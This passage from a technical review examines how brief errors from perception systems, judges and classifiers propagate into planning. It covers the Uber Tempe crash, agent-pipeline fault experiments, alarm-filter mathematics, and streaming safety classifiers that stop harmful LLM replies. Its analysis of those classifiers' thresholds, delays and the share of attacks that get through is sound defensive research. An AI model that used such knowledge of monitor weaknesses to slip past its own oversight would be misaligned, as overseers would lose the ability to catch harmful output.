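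Uber first shortened the action suppression and then removed it. The revised software could brake to reduce the severity of a crash as well as to prevent one, and the limit on how fast braking could build up rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. In the rough calculation above, the higher limit and immediate braking would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. Uber also moved its radars to a different frequency so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

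At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was about 88 metres away. It predicted that she would cross in front of the car and began to brake with more than four seconds left, which would have prevented the collision.

The simulation is weak evidence about the benefit of keeping the history. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the September version included other changes, and Uber did not test them separately. The September version also labelled Herzberg correctly early on, so the result does not show what would have happened if the labels had kept changing.

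Uber reported that removing the suppression had not led to more hard braking from false alarms. That finding comes from driving at up to 25 mph, whereas the Tempe cars drove at up to 45 mph. At higher speeds a car has to react to objects further away, where labels may be less reliable, so removing the suppression could cause more false alarms.

### The probable cause

The NTSB named as the probable cause the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It did not name the software. Phone records show that she was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

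An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to react. Four days after the crash, police officers drove the same car towards a colleague who stood near the scene in dark clothing with a bicycle. The officer driving could see the colleague when the car was still 637 feet (194 metres) from the point of impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

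The contributing causes cited by the NTSB included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system closely when it rarely fails. The NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's. About five months before the crash, Uber had also begun sending out cars with one operator instead of two.

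Two other contributing causes lay outside the company. Herzberg crossed the road away from a crosswalk while impaired, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and Arizona's transport department did not adequately supervise automated vehicle testing.

In its detailed findings, the NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from known limits of its software, including the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported meeting pedestrians who crossed mid-block. The NTSB also concluded that the ban on emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing more dangerous.

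The faults in the software and in the oversight made each other worse. Holding back the brakes for a second was defensible only if an alert person was ready to use them, and Uber had done little to make sure of that. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, described the actions of both the software and the operator as symptoms of the ineffective safety culture, as IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reported. None of these findings settles who was legally responsible, since the NTSB does not assign blame. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*

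### Lost history in other driving systems

Uber's fix preserves an object's history when its label changes, but not when the tracker loses the object. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes a collision in which a Cruise robotaxi lost track of a pedestrian two seconds before hitting them, and afterwards tracked and classified them only intermittently.

Losing an obstacle's past positions, which kept Uber's planner from detecting a danger, can also make a car freeze. In a driving system tested for *ADPerf* (2025), slow processing made the software drop frames of sensor data. If the tracker had not detected an obstacle for more than a second, it treated the obstacle as gone. When the obstacle reappeared in the next frame, it had no past positions, so the software predicted its path badly. The planner kept replanning because the obstacle's detected position departed from the prediction,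 and this took so much computation that the car froze.

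## How far an upstream error travels: experiments with planners and agents

To find out how much harm one wrong verdict does by itself, researchers run a system on a task, run it again on the same task with a single fault inserted upstream, and compare the two runs. The Tempe crash and Uber's later simulation can't show this, because several things went wrong at once in the crash and the simulation changed several parts of the software together.

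### Comparing a faulty run with a clean one

*Beyond Task Success* (Lee and Zhang, 2026) made this comparison at four points in a simulated robot's software. An encoder turns the robot's camera images into lists of numbers, called representations. A network called a world model predicts the representations that will follow a given series of actions, and the planner picks the actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

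| Stage | How to compare the two runs | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Encode the clean and the degraded images | The distance between them, relative to the change in one normal step |
| Prediction | Give both versions the same actions | The share of the initial difference that remains five steps later |
| Plan | Score the same 300 candidate action sequences with both versions | The rank, with degraded images, of the sequence that came first with clean ones |
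| Outcome | Let the robot act on each plan | The difference in success rate |

The actions have to match at the prediction stage because different actions would lead to different predictions even if the fault had no effect. The candidates have to match at the plan stage because the planner draws them at random, so two separate searches would differ even without the fault.

In a system with a classifier, an error can pass from the score to the verdict, the chosen action and the result. It can stop at any step. The score may move without crossing the threshold, the planner may choose the same action despite a changed verdict, or a different action may work equally well.

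### Errors that change the plan

Standard accuracy scores for object detectors mostly ignore what the planner does with a detection. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) gives the example of a detector reporting a car that isn't there. A common accuracy score penalises this error about equally whether the false car is directly ahead, where it could cause dangerous braking, or 30 metres behind, where it hardly matters.

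Their alternative, planning KL-divergence or PKL, compares the plan based on the true objects with the plan based on the detector's output. The planner is a neural network that reads a map and the objects from the past two seconds. For each of 16 moments in the next four seconds, it gives a probability to every position the car might occupy. The metric adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

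PKL = Σ D(p(x(t+Δ) | true objects) ‖ p(x(t+Δ) | detected objects)),

where the sum runs over the future moments Δ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose there are only two possible positions, "further along the lane" and "stopped", and the planner gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when it has the true objects. A phantom behind the car leaves these probabilities unchanged and adds nothing to the PKL, but a phantom ahead might reverse them, which adds 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76.

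Philion and colleagues showed people scenes on which PKL and the standard scores disagreed, and they agreed with PKL 79% of the time. The metric assumes that other road users do not react to the car, and its results depend on the planner chosen. It also averages over moments, so it measures flips poorly. A detector that makes the planner alternate between driving and stopping could score about the same as one that causes a single long stop.

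*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) explains mathematically why some errors have no effect on a plan. Suppose a vector μ describes the perceived scene, and the planner prefers action a to action b when the product ⟨μ, ΔU⟩ is positive, where ΔU represents the difference in value between the two actions. An error Δμ changes the preference by ⟨Δμ, ΔU⟩. Any part of the error at right angles to ΔU has no effect, however large. An error along ΔU can strengthen the preference for the right action.

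In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested how prediction errors affect a planner in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the world, but only six, such as the positions of the agent and the key, affect the right choice. They added noise to a model's predictions of these numbers. The planner reached the goal 97% of the time when only the irrelevant numbers were noisy, but 37% of the time when most of the noise was on the relevant ones, even though the total error was almost the same in both cases (0.151 and 0.152).

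Across 55 models, success had a correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers. Small errors did no harm even in the relevant numbers, because the planner rounded each position to the nearest cell.

Only seven of the 55 models had learned from data, and neither measure ranked those seven reliably. Another learned model had seen very few key pickups in training. Its average errors were small, but it never predicted that the agent would be carrying the key, and the planner failed every time.

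### Stale frames in a robot's history

Lee and Zhang tested ten kinds of image degradation on 50 tasks in which a simulated robot moves a drawer. The world model reads a short history of frames, labeled here A, B and C, with C the newest. In one condition they replaced B with a copy of A, and in another, C with a copy of B.

| Degradation | Change in representation | Share left in prediction | Median rank of the clean plan |
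|---|---|---|---|
| Older frame stale (A, A, C) | 0.790 | 0.037 | 1 |
| Newest frame stale (A, B, B) | 0.792 | 0.571 | 19 |
| 40% of new frames dropped at random | 0.463 | 0.045 | 1 |
| Overexposed images | 2.224 | 0.083 | 1 |

Replacing either the newest frame or the older one with a stale frame changed the input by almost the same amount, but only replacing the newest had much effect on the typical plan. Replacing the older frame still moved the best plan out of first place in 22 of the 50 tasks. Random frame loss had little effect, probably because the newest frame was missing in only 21 of the 46 tasks where the planner used a history with a dropped frame.

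A brief flip in a verdict should matter most if it happens just as the planner decides. A planner that decides once a second may never use a wrong verdict that lasts a tenth of a second, but if it does, it may follow the resulting plan until its next decision.

The effect on the robot's success is much less certain. The success rate was 60% with clean images and 66% with a delay of ten steps, even though the delay pushed the plan ranked best on clean images down to about 90th of 300. For all ten degradations, the confidence interval for the change in success rate included zero. Another plan may have worked equally well, or the robot may have corrected itself when it planned again.

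A smaller test with a cube gives some evidence that using delayed frames can cause failure. Lee and Zhang included only tasks that the planner had solved with clean images. With a ten-step delay and one world model, the planner solved all ten tasks in which it never used a delayed frame, but only two of the five in which it did. With another world model, it solved all five tasks without delayed frames and nine of the twelve with them. Tasks that exposed the planner to delayed frames may also have been harder, which would explain part of the difference.

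### A wrong step in a chain of agents

In the robot experiment, new images kept arriving, but each agent in a chain of language-model agents may see only the previous one's message. In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a chain of four agents that solved mathematics problems. The agents extracted the facts, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer.

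The researchers added a false step and a wrong answer to the first agent's message. They varied how many of the three later agents could also see the original problem. The table shows how many of 120 problems the agents solved when none of the later agents could see the original problem and when all three could.

| Model | Hidden, no fault | Hidden, fault | Shown, no fault | Shown, fault | One agent alone |
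|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 68 | 25 | 104 | 72 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 | 24 | 97 | 69 | 98 |
| Phi-4 | 100 | 23 | 99 | 70 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 16 | 46 | 44 | 62 |

The result is clearest for Phi-4, where showing the problem tripled the number of problems solved after a fault but made no difference without one. For Qwen3-14B, showing the problem helped nearly as much without a fault as with one, so much of the gain may have come from repairing a weakness in the chain itself. Llama did so badly without a fault that adding one caused no detectable drop in performance.

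Showing agents the problem helped because of its content, not because it made the prompt longer. When Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the problem with a blank, Qwen3-14B solved only 23 problems after a fault. Showing the real problem to only the next agent in the chain raised the number solved from 25 to 64 and lengthened the text processed by about 7%. Showing it to more agents added at most eight solved problems.

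An extra agent that inspected the messages also needed to see the problem. When it could not see the problem, the inspector changed no result for either Qwen model after a fault, and it reduced the accuracy of fault-free Phi-4 and Llama chains by 19 and 13 percentage points, respectively. Giving later agents all the earlier messages did not make up for withholding the problem, because those messages included the fault.

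The experiment used one severe fault, problems with checkable answers, and fairly small models with their reasoning mode turned off. Common agent frameworks also pass on more than the previous message. Still, a planner that receives only the label "bicycle" is in much the same position as an agent that receives only a wrong intermediate result. If the planner also receives the object's measured positions, it has data it could use to correct the label.

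### Reversing a correct decision

A language model can also reverse its decision when conditions have not changed. Chauhan and Pendyala (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, put 15 open-weight models in charge of a load balancer, software that spreads web requests across several servers. About a third of the servers failed 5% of their requests throughout each ten-minute run, so the right decision never changed.

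Every ten seconds, the model received each server's error rate. It could change a server's share of the traffic, drain the server (stop sending it new requests) or restore it. The best runs cut the failures that clients saw by 96–97%, compared with leaving the load balancer alone. Models with more than about three billion active parameters typically cut them by about 88%. Some smaller models made little difference or increased failures, in the worst case to nearly eight times as many.

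The language models usually identified the faulty servers but often failed to keep them out of use. In 149 of the 224 runs with a language model, the model drained every faulty server at some point and never drained a healthy one, but 83 of those runs ended with at least one faulty server back in use. Faulty servers switched between drained and active about four times per run on average, while healthy ones almost never did.

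To discourage hasty reversals, the prompt included advice to restore traffic gradually once a server's error rate "stays at 0 for several intervals". But a drained server receives no new requests, so it soon stops producing errors. The error rate shown to the model was a two-minute average, so it would reach zero about two minutes after a drain, whether or not the server had recovered. The drain itself therefore probably produced the zero error rate that led the model to restore traffic.

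Chauhan and Pendyala instead describe the models as second-guessing a correct decision. They did not vary the prompt, so their results can't show whether the advice reduced reversals or caused some of them. Testing a drained server from time to time is also reasonable if servers sometimes recover, but these servers never did.

With reasoning mode turned on, models reversed themselves more often (8.6 times per run, against 6.1 without it), but they ended with the right servers drained in more runs (38%, against 22%). Failures fell by about 86% either way. At its highest reasoning effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took so long that it completed fewer than half of its 60 decisions, and its reduction in failures dropped to 74%.

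All the runs used one random seed and one type of fault, and the largest model had 35 billion parameters. Stronger models may be steadier, though they would face the same misleading error rate.

### The same accuracy with different timing

None of these three experiments compares scattered errors with the same number of consecutive ones. Such comparisons are also rare in driving and robotics, and most of the available evidence comes from studies that change something else along with the timing of the errors.

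*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) paired models that predict other road users' movements with two planners in 50 simulated driving scenes. Two of the predictors, MTR and Autobot, had the same average error on standard test data, 0.60 metres, but Autobot's predictions for the same future moment changed about twice as much as MTR's from one step to the next.

With a planner that used only the most likely prediction for each road user, MTR scored 0.697 on a combined measure of safety, progress and comfort, and Autobot scored 0.585. With a planner that prepared for several possible predictions and delayed choosing between them, the difference was much smaller, 0.818 against 0.790. This fits the idea that a planner with alternatives ready suffers less from unstable input. But MTR was also more accurate in the simulated scenes, with an error of 0.94 metres against 1.07,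 so its steadier predictions may not explain the whole difference in scores.

Stable predictions can partly make up for being inaccurate. A simple predictor that extrapolated each road user's current motion had errors several times larger than MTR's, but its predictions changed less between steps. With the planner that used one prediction, it matched MTR's score of 0.697, though it had collisions in 18% of scenes, compared with 12% for MTR. With the other planner, it had the lowest score of all.

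How long phantom objects last can matter more than how many there are. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* compares two detection systems on the same recordings. The first produced 36,239 phantom cars and the second 40,172. The first system's phantoms lasted longer, so the estimated total speed lost to needless braking was 60,242 metres per second, compared with 39,955 for the second. On another dataset, the second system had the greater loss, and it produced almost twice as many phantoms as the first. These figures were calculated from recorded detections, without a planner that could respond to them.

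*Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) tested a robot that kept scanning until it had enough evidence that its path was safe. With strong but independent noise, the robot had no collisions in 54 scenarios but failed to finish 14 of them. With a persistent bias in the readings, it finished none, and its safety guarantee no longer applied. A robot that used a fixed number of scans finished 30 of the biased scenarios and collided in seven. The noise level also differed between the two conditions, so the difference in results may not be due to the bias alone.

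Other studies leave the question open. In *REINS* (2026), dropping 5% of input frames raised the collision rate from 5.67% to 6.88% for a driving planner that simulated several steps ahead before acting, and from 12.83% to 16.50% for a rival planner. Those rates do not distinguish isolated gaps from long ones. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (2026) varies how closely a robot's position and speed errors are related within each step, but keeps the errors independent from one step to the next. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) combines a monitor's verdicts over five steps and compares the result with human labels, but leaves the effect on driving to future work.

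In a simple, direct test, researchers could run the same planner on the same set of errors, with the errors scattered in one condition and consecutive in the other.

### What absorbs a flip and what amplifies it

A rough model helps explain why some systems recover from an error and others do not. Suppose an error of size 1 enters at one step, and each later step multiplies it by g. If g is below 1, the error fades, and its total over all steps is 1 + g + g² + ... = 1/(1 − g), which is 2 for g = 0.5 and 10 for g = 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the error never fades.

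Fresh input lowers g because new observations replace the wrong one. Extra information also lowers g if the planner can use it to work out the right answer independently, as with the original problem in the chain of agents. But the results with full message histories show that copying an error into several places does not add such information.

A memory tied to the label has the opposite effect. If a planner discards an object's history whenever the label changes, as Uber's did, and needs h steps to build a usable one, a single wrong label can leave it without a usable history for far more than one step. If the label changes more often than once every h steps, the planner never has a usable history, even if most of the labels are right.

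Reversible actions limit the damage from a flip that reaches the planner. When a language model wrongly restored a faulty server, the server failed only 5% of its requests, and the model could drain it again ten seconds later. This may be why so many reversals did so little harm. If a permission check wrongly approves the deletion of a file that has no backup, a correct verdict at the next step comes too late. None of the experiments varied how reversible the actions were, so this claim rests mainly on reasoning.

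An action may also be reversible only for a while. In a scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car's tracker loses a stopped vehicle ahead after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Before the ninth miss, the tracker still has the vehicle's position, so one correct detection resets the count.

Feedback can keep an error alive even if the planner has learned not to trust its input. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, studied simulated robot arms that learned from human demonstrations with noisy readings of an object's position. In the demonstrations, the arm was always moving towards the object, so the arm's own position was a clue to where the object was. The robots learned to combine this clue with the reading, giving the reading a weight of

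α = V / (V + s²),

where s² is the variance of the noise in the reading and V is the variance of the error in the clue. For one type of robot policy, the clue behaved as if its typical error were 6.9 millimetres. With reading noise of 12 millimetres, α is 47.6/(47.6 + 144), or about 0.25. If the reading shifted by 10 millimetres during a recorded demonstration, the robot's estimate should therefore shift by only about 2.5.

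This protection weakened or disappeared when the robots controlled their own movements. Once a persistent error in the reading drew the arm towards the wrong place, the arm's position became evidence for that place. In all 15 policies that Malili could test properly, the robot's aim followed a constant error more closely than α predicted. In eight of them, the response was at least 80% as large as in a policy trained without noise. Rapid random errors partly averaged out over successive readings, even in policies trained without noise.

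## Smoothing scores and waiting for repeated signals

If a judge's errors are brief, a system can keep most of them from reaching its planner by averaging recent scores before applying the threshold, or by applying the threshold at every step and acting only after several verdicts that something is wrong. Both methods delay the response to real events.

Refineries, power stations and chemical plants had this problem long before language models did. A plant's alarm system compares readings from hundreds or thousands of sensors with fixed limits, and noise can briefly push a reading over its limit. *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, 2013) describes the 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, which injured 26 people. Operators received an alarm every two to three seconds during the incident, and two of them had to handle 275 alarms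 in the last ten minutes. *Data Driven Methods for Analysis and Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Afzal, 2017) reports averages of 36 to 54 alarms an hour in three industries, compared with a benchmark of at most six. The basic remedies are filters, which average the readings; delay-timers, which require several readings in a row beyond the limit; and deadbands, which set separate limits for starting and ending an alarm.

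### Averaging the scores

A moving average over M steps replaces the score s(t) with

a(t) = [s(t) + s(t−1) + ... + s(t−M+1)] / M.

If the errors in M scores are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the error in their average has standard deviation σ/√M. Averaging 16 scores therefore cuts the noise to a quarter.

The delay depends on the threshold. Suppose a real event makes the score jump from a steady low level to a steady high one. After j steps, the average has covered j/M of the gap, so with M = 16 it reaches a threshold halfway up after eight steps.

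An exponential moving average mixes each new score with the previous average:

e(t) = γ s(t) + (1−γ) e(t−1).

In an exponential moving average, a score from k steps ago has a weight of γ(1−γ)^k, so old scores fade gradually instead of dropping out of a window. If the score jumps to a new level and stays there, the average covers 1 − (1−γ)^j of the gap in j steps. With γ = 0.1, it gets halfway in about seven steps.

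An exponential average that gives the newest score weight γ reduces independent noise with standard deviation σ to σ√(γ/(2−γ)), or about 23% of σ for γ = 0.1. A moving average must cover 19 steps to reduce noise as much. After a sudden change in the score, this moving average takes ten steps to get halfway to the new level, while the exponential average takes seven. But the exponential average covers the last part of the change more slowly. If the threshold is 90% of the way to the new level, the exponential average takes 22 steps to reach it and the moving average takes 18.

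Adnan simulated a sensor that gave one reading a second, averaging 0 in normal operation and 3 during a fault. With the alarm limit at 1.7, the raw readings produced 39 false alarms and 263 missed ones, and the alarm started almost as soon as the fault did. A moving average over eight readings cut false alarms to 0 and missed alarms to 31, but the alarm started six seconds late.

Adnan chose a window length by calculating the false-alarm rate, the missed-alarm rate and the expected delay together. These correspond to a judge's false-positive rate, miss rate and mean detection delay. Raising the limit lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the missed-alarm rate, so for each window Adnan chose the limit that made the two rates equal.

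| Readings averaged | False-alarm and missed-alarm rate | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9% | 1.33 seconds |
| 3 | 4.2% | 1.65 seconds |
| 4 | 2.3% | 1.95 seconds |
| 5 | 1.4% | 2.3 seconds |
| 8 | 0.3% | 3.1 seconds |

If a plant can accept 5% for both rates and a delay of two seconds, windows of three and four readings qualify. If no window qualifies, the engineers have to relax a requirement or find a better sensor. The eight-reading window is faster here than in the first simulation mainly because its limit is 0.94 instead of 1.7.

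### Waiting for repeated flags

An n-in-a-row rule acts at step t only if the last n verdicts were all flags:

v(t) = v(t−1) = ... = v(t−n+1) = 1.

Uber's one-second action suppression worked similarly. A rule that requires n signals in a row adds n−1 steps to the delay if the judge is perfect, and more if it isn't, because one missed step resets the count.

Suppose the judge flags each step independently with probability q, and let W(n) be the mean wait for n flags in a row. The system must first get n−1 in a row and then take one more step. That step completes the run with probability q, and otherwise the count starts again from zero:

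W(n) = W(n−1) + 1 + (1−q) W(n).

Starting from W(0) = 0, this gives

W(n) = (1 − qⁿ) / ((1−q) qⁿ).

The formula gives the mean time to a false alarm if q is the false-positive rate, and the mean time to detect a real event if q is the detection rate. For a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, requiring three flags in a row instead of one increases the mean time to a false alarm from 20 steps to about 8,420. If the judge flags 90% of the steps in a real event, the mean time to detect the event increases from 1.1 steps to 3.7.

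The delay grows quickly with longer runs or a weaker judge. A judge with a 90% detection rate takes 18.7 steps on average to raise ten flags in a row, and one with a 70% rate takes 115. Adnan notes that in practice a ten-second delay-timer rarely delays an alarm by about ten seconds, contrary to common belief.

A k-of-n rule tolerates some misses. It acts if at least k of the last n verdicts were flags:

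v(t) + v(t−1) + ... + v(t−n+1) ≥ k.

With independent flags, the probability that any given window meets this condition is

Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1−q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i steps out of n. The delay is at least k steps. Adnan found no simple formula for its mean in the general case, and instead computed it by treating each pattern of recent flags as a separate state and working out the chances of moving between states. For the judge above, a 3-of-4 rule detects a real event in 3.4 steps on average, a little faster than three in a row, but the mean time to a false alarm falls to about 3,000 steps.

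Adnan's own comparisons show the same trade-off between accuracy and speed. Of the rules tested, requiring five signals in a row was the most accurate but the slowest, while 3-of-5 was the fastest. The k-of-n rules also had the advantage that their performance changed less when the alarm limit moved.

A system also needs a rule for ending an alarm. If an alarm starts after three flags in a row and ends at the first unflagged step, it is on for only 0.9³, or 73%, of a long real event, compared with 90% for a rule that acts on every flag. If it ends only after three unflagged steps in a row, the 73% rises to 99.7%, according to Adnan's formulas. The share of normal time spent in false alarm rises only from about 0.01% to 0.04%.

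### False flags that come in runs

These results assume that errors are independent, which Adnan acknowledges is a restrictive assumption and which is unlikely to hold for video or text.

Suppose the judge still flags 5% of harmless steps, but each false flag is now followed by another with probability 0.8. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the probability of a flag after an unflagged step must be 0.05 × 0.2/0.95, or 1 in 95. The first false flag therefore takes an average of 95 steps to appear, instead of 20, but it starts a run that lasts five steps on average.

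Of these runs, 0.8², or 64%, reach three flags. On average, each attempt takes 95 steps to produce a first flag and another 1.8 to either reach three or end, so the mean time to three in a row is (95 + 1.8)/0.64, or about 151 steps.

| Rule | Steps to a false alarm, independent errors | Steps to a false alarm, errors in runs | Steps to detect a real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 20 | 95 | 1.1 |
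| Two in a row | 420 | 120 | 2.3 |
| Three in a row | 8,420 | 151 | 3.7 |
| Three of the last four | 3,005 | 151 | 3.4 |

(The last column assumes independent misses.)

Requiring three flags instead of one now makes false alarms only about 1.6 times rarer, for the same extra delay. To get back to one false alarm in 8,420 steps, the system would have to wait for 21 flags in a row, which would take 81 steps on average in a real event. In practice the wait would probably be shorter, because misses are also likely to come in runs, but it could not be less than 21 steps.

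Averaging loses much of its benefit for the same reason. If errors are as correlated from step to step as these false flags, a 16-step moving average cuts the noise to about 63% of its original size, compared with 25% if the errors were independent.

To choose a waiting time, an engineer needs to know both the false-positive rate and how long runs of false positives last in real recordings.

### Classifiers that read a reply as a model writes it

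A streaming safety classifier scores a language model's reply at every token, so the service can stop a harmful answer partway through. Since one flag can end the reply, even rare errors matter. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of a false flag, a harmless reply of 1,000 tokens would have a 9.5% chance of being flagged at least once. Requiring two flags in a row would cut that to about 0.001%, though errors in real text are unlikely to be independent.

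*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a probe that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations at each token. This sum is a logit, a score that is zero when the estimated probability of harm is 50% and rises or falls without limit as the probability approaches 100% or 0%.

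When training the probe, Cunningham and colleagues averaged its logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one token with an unusually high score could not get a whole reply flagged. When running the probe, they replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores. They did not try the exponential average in training, so the probe runs with a different kind of smoothing from the one it was trained with.

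Each training label covers a whole exchange, although a harmful reply may begin harmlessly. If half the replies with a certain opening turn harmful later, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving more weight to positions where the averaged logit z̄(t) was high:

w(t) = exp(z̄(t)) / Σ exp(z̄(u)), summed over all positions u.

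A position with an averaged logit of 3 has about 400 times the weight of one at −3, so the harmless opening of a harmful reply has little effect on training, while a high peak in a harmless reply has a large effect. The resulting score estimates whether harm has already appeared, not how the exchange will end, so the test for excess movement in forecasts doesn't apply to it.

Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of attacks that got through in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break the safeguards. Every probe was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Using both changes together worked best, with about 1.4% of attacks getting through. The test counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised a flag at any point in the reply, so it does not measure how much smoothing delayed the flags.

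In the full system, a second classifier checks exchanges that the probe marks as suspicious. During a month of real traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to this classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the 0.05% is not a false-positive rate.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes of this kind still raised false alarms over a few technical terms in harmless expert conversations. They changed the training to score each exchange by the average of its eight highest-scoring windows, which reduces the influence of any single peak. They also penalized uneven scores among the suspicious parts of harmless exchanges. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless exchanges, the new probe detected about 36% more harmful exchanges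 than strong earlier streaming probes did.

The gain was smaller in tests of each change on chemical weapons data. On a 100-point measure that emphasises low false-positive rates, the score of a probe for Llama 3.1 rose from 78.9 to 81.0 with the eight windows and to 81.7 with the penalty added, but the standard deviations were as large as 2.8 points. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so all eight can come from one stretch of 23 tokens rather than from separate parts of the conversation.

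In use, the formula from He and colleagues applies an exponential moving average with γ = 0.1 to logits already averaged over 16 tokens. After a sudden jump, this double smoothing takes 16 tokens to get halfway to the new level, about twice as long as either kind alone.

Other designs don't smooth the score. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, describes a probe that rates each reply by its highest token score. For comparison, the team trained another probe on the same data and base model with the Constitutional Classifiers++ training method. SingProbe had a slightly higher average F1 score on eight sets of labelled replies (87.3% against 86.5%), and both probes wrongly flagged about 0.01% of replies in a test on harmless questions. Training may therefore make false peaks rare enough that a probe can act on a single token. But the harmless questions covered subjects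 such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, which are much easier to distinguish from weapons research than a conversation between biologists is.

Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) averages the model's internal features instead of the final score. It keeps several exponential moving averages at once, each with a new-value weight of

α = 1 − e^(−1/λ),

where λ is the effective length of the memory in tokens. (A weight of 0.1 corresponds to about 9.5 tokens.) The classifier receives these averages together with the current features, so it can still respond to a sudden change. On replies, this version had an average F1 of 85.8% with the model Qwen3-8B, compared with 81.5% for a version without memory. With Qwen3.5-9B the figures were 83.3% and 79.5%.

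Of the unsafe replies that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. That may be partly due to the test data. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, most unsafe replies in existing datasets become harmful near the start, so a classifier can do well by reacting to the user's question. A good streaming classifier should flag a reply only once the harm begins. The report's benchmark, SingStreamBench, includes safe refusals of harmful requests and replies with a long safe passage before the harmful part.

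### Detection and delay with a limit on false alarms

Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate model that checks another model's output, stops a reply only after it has labelled two consecutive tokens unsafe. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) compared it with SingProbe and their own classifier, ToRA. ToRA adds a small trained module to the language model and acts on a single token. They set the thresholds so that each classifier flagged at most 5%, or at most 1%, of 1,703 safe replies, then ran all three on 813 unsafe replies from a dataset that marks the first unsafe sentence.

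| False-alarm limit | Classifier | Unsafe replies detected | First flag inside the marked unsafe text | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 77.1% | 7 tokens |
| 5% | SingProbe | 71.8% | 61.5% | 7 tokens |
| 5% | ToRA | 83.6% | 75.6% | 5 tokens |
| 1% | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 61.0% | 43.3% | 17 tokens |
| 1% | SingProbe | 48.5% | 37.0% | 12 tokens |
| 1% | ToRA | 59.5% | 50.2% | 8.3 tokens |

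Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% lowered every classifier's detection rate by more than 20 percentage points and lengthened every delay. Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag also fell outside the marked text more often, in 17.7% of unsafe replies, up from 7.6%. A stricter threshold should produce fewer premature flags, so the increase probably came from flags that arrived after the first unsafe sentence had ended.

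Zibakhsh and colleagues point out that the two-token rule may explain part of the difference in delay between Qwen3Guard-Stream and ToRA. The difference grows from two tokens to almost nine under the stricter limit, as the formula for n in a row would predict. If a classifier flags 90% of unsafe tokens independently, waiting for a second flag adds about one token to the mean delay. If a stricter threshold cuts that share to 25%, the mean wait is four tokens for one flag and 20 for two in a row. But the classifiers differ in other ways, and SingProbe took 12 tokens at the 1% limit even though it needs only one high score.

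Training had a larger effect on delay. Zibakhsh and colleagues trained ToRA with labels showing where the unsafe content began, which they obtained by running Qwen3Guard-Stream on the training replies. In a pilot without those labels, ToRA detected about as many unsafe replies at the 5% limit (85.0%), but its median delay was 25 tokens instead of five.

On a separate set of safe replies, the thresholds meant to flag at most 5% flagged 8.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 8.3% for ToRA, while SingProbe stayed within the limit at 4.8%. All the results come from versions built on or for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from replaying finished replies, so larger systems may have different delays.

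### Short events and steady bias

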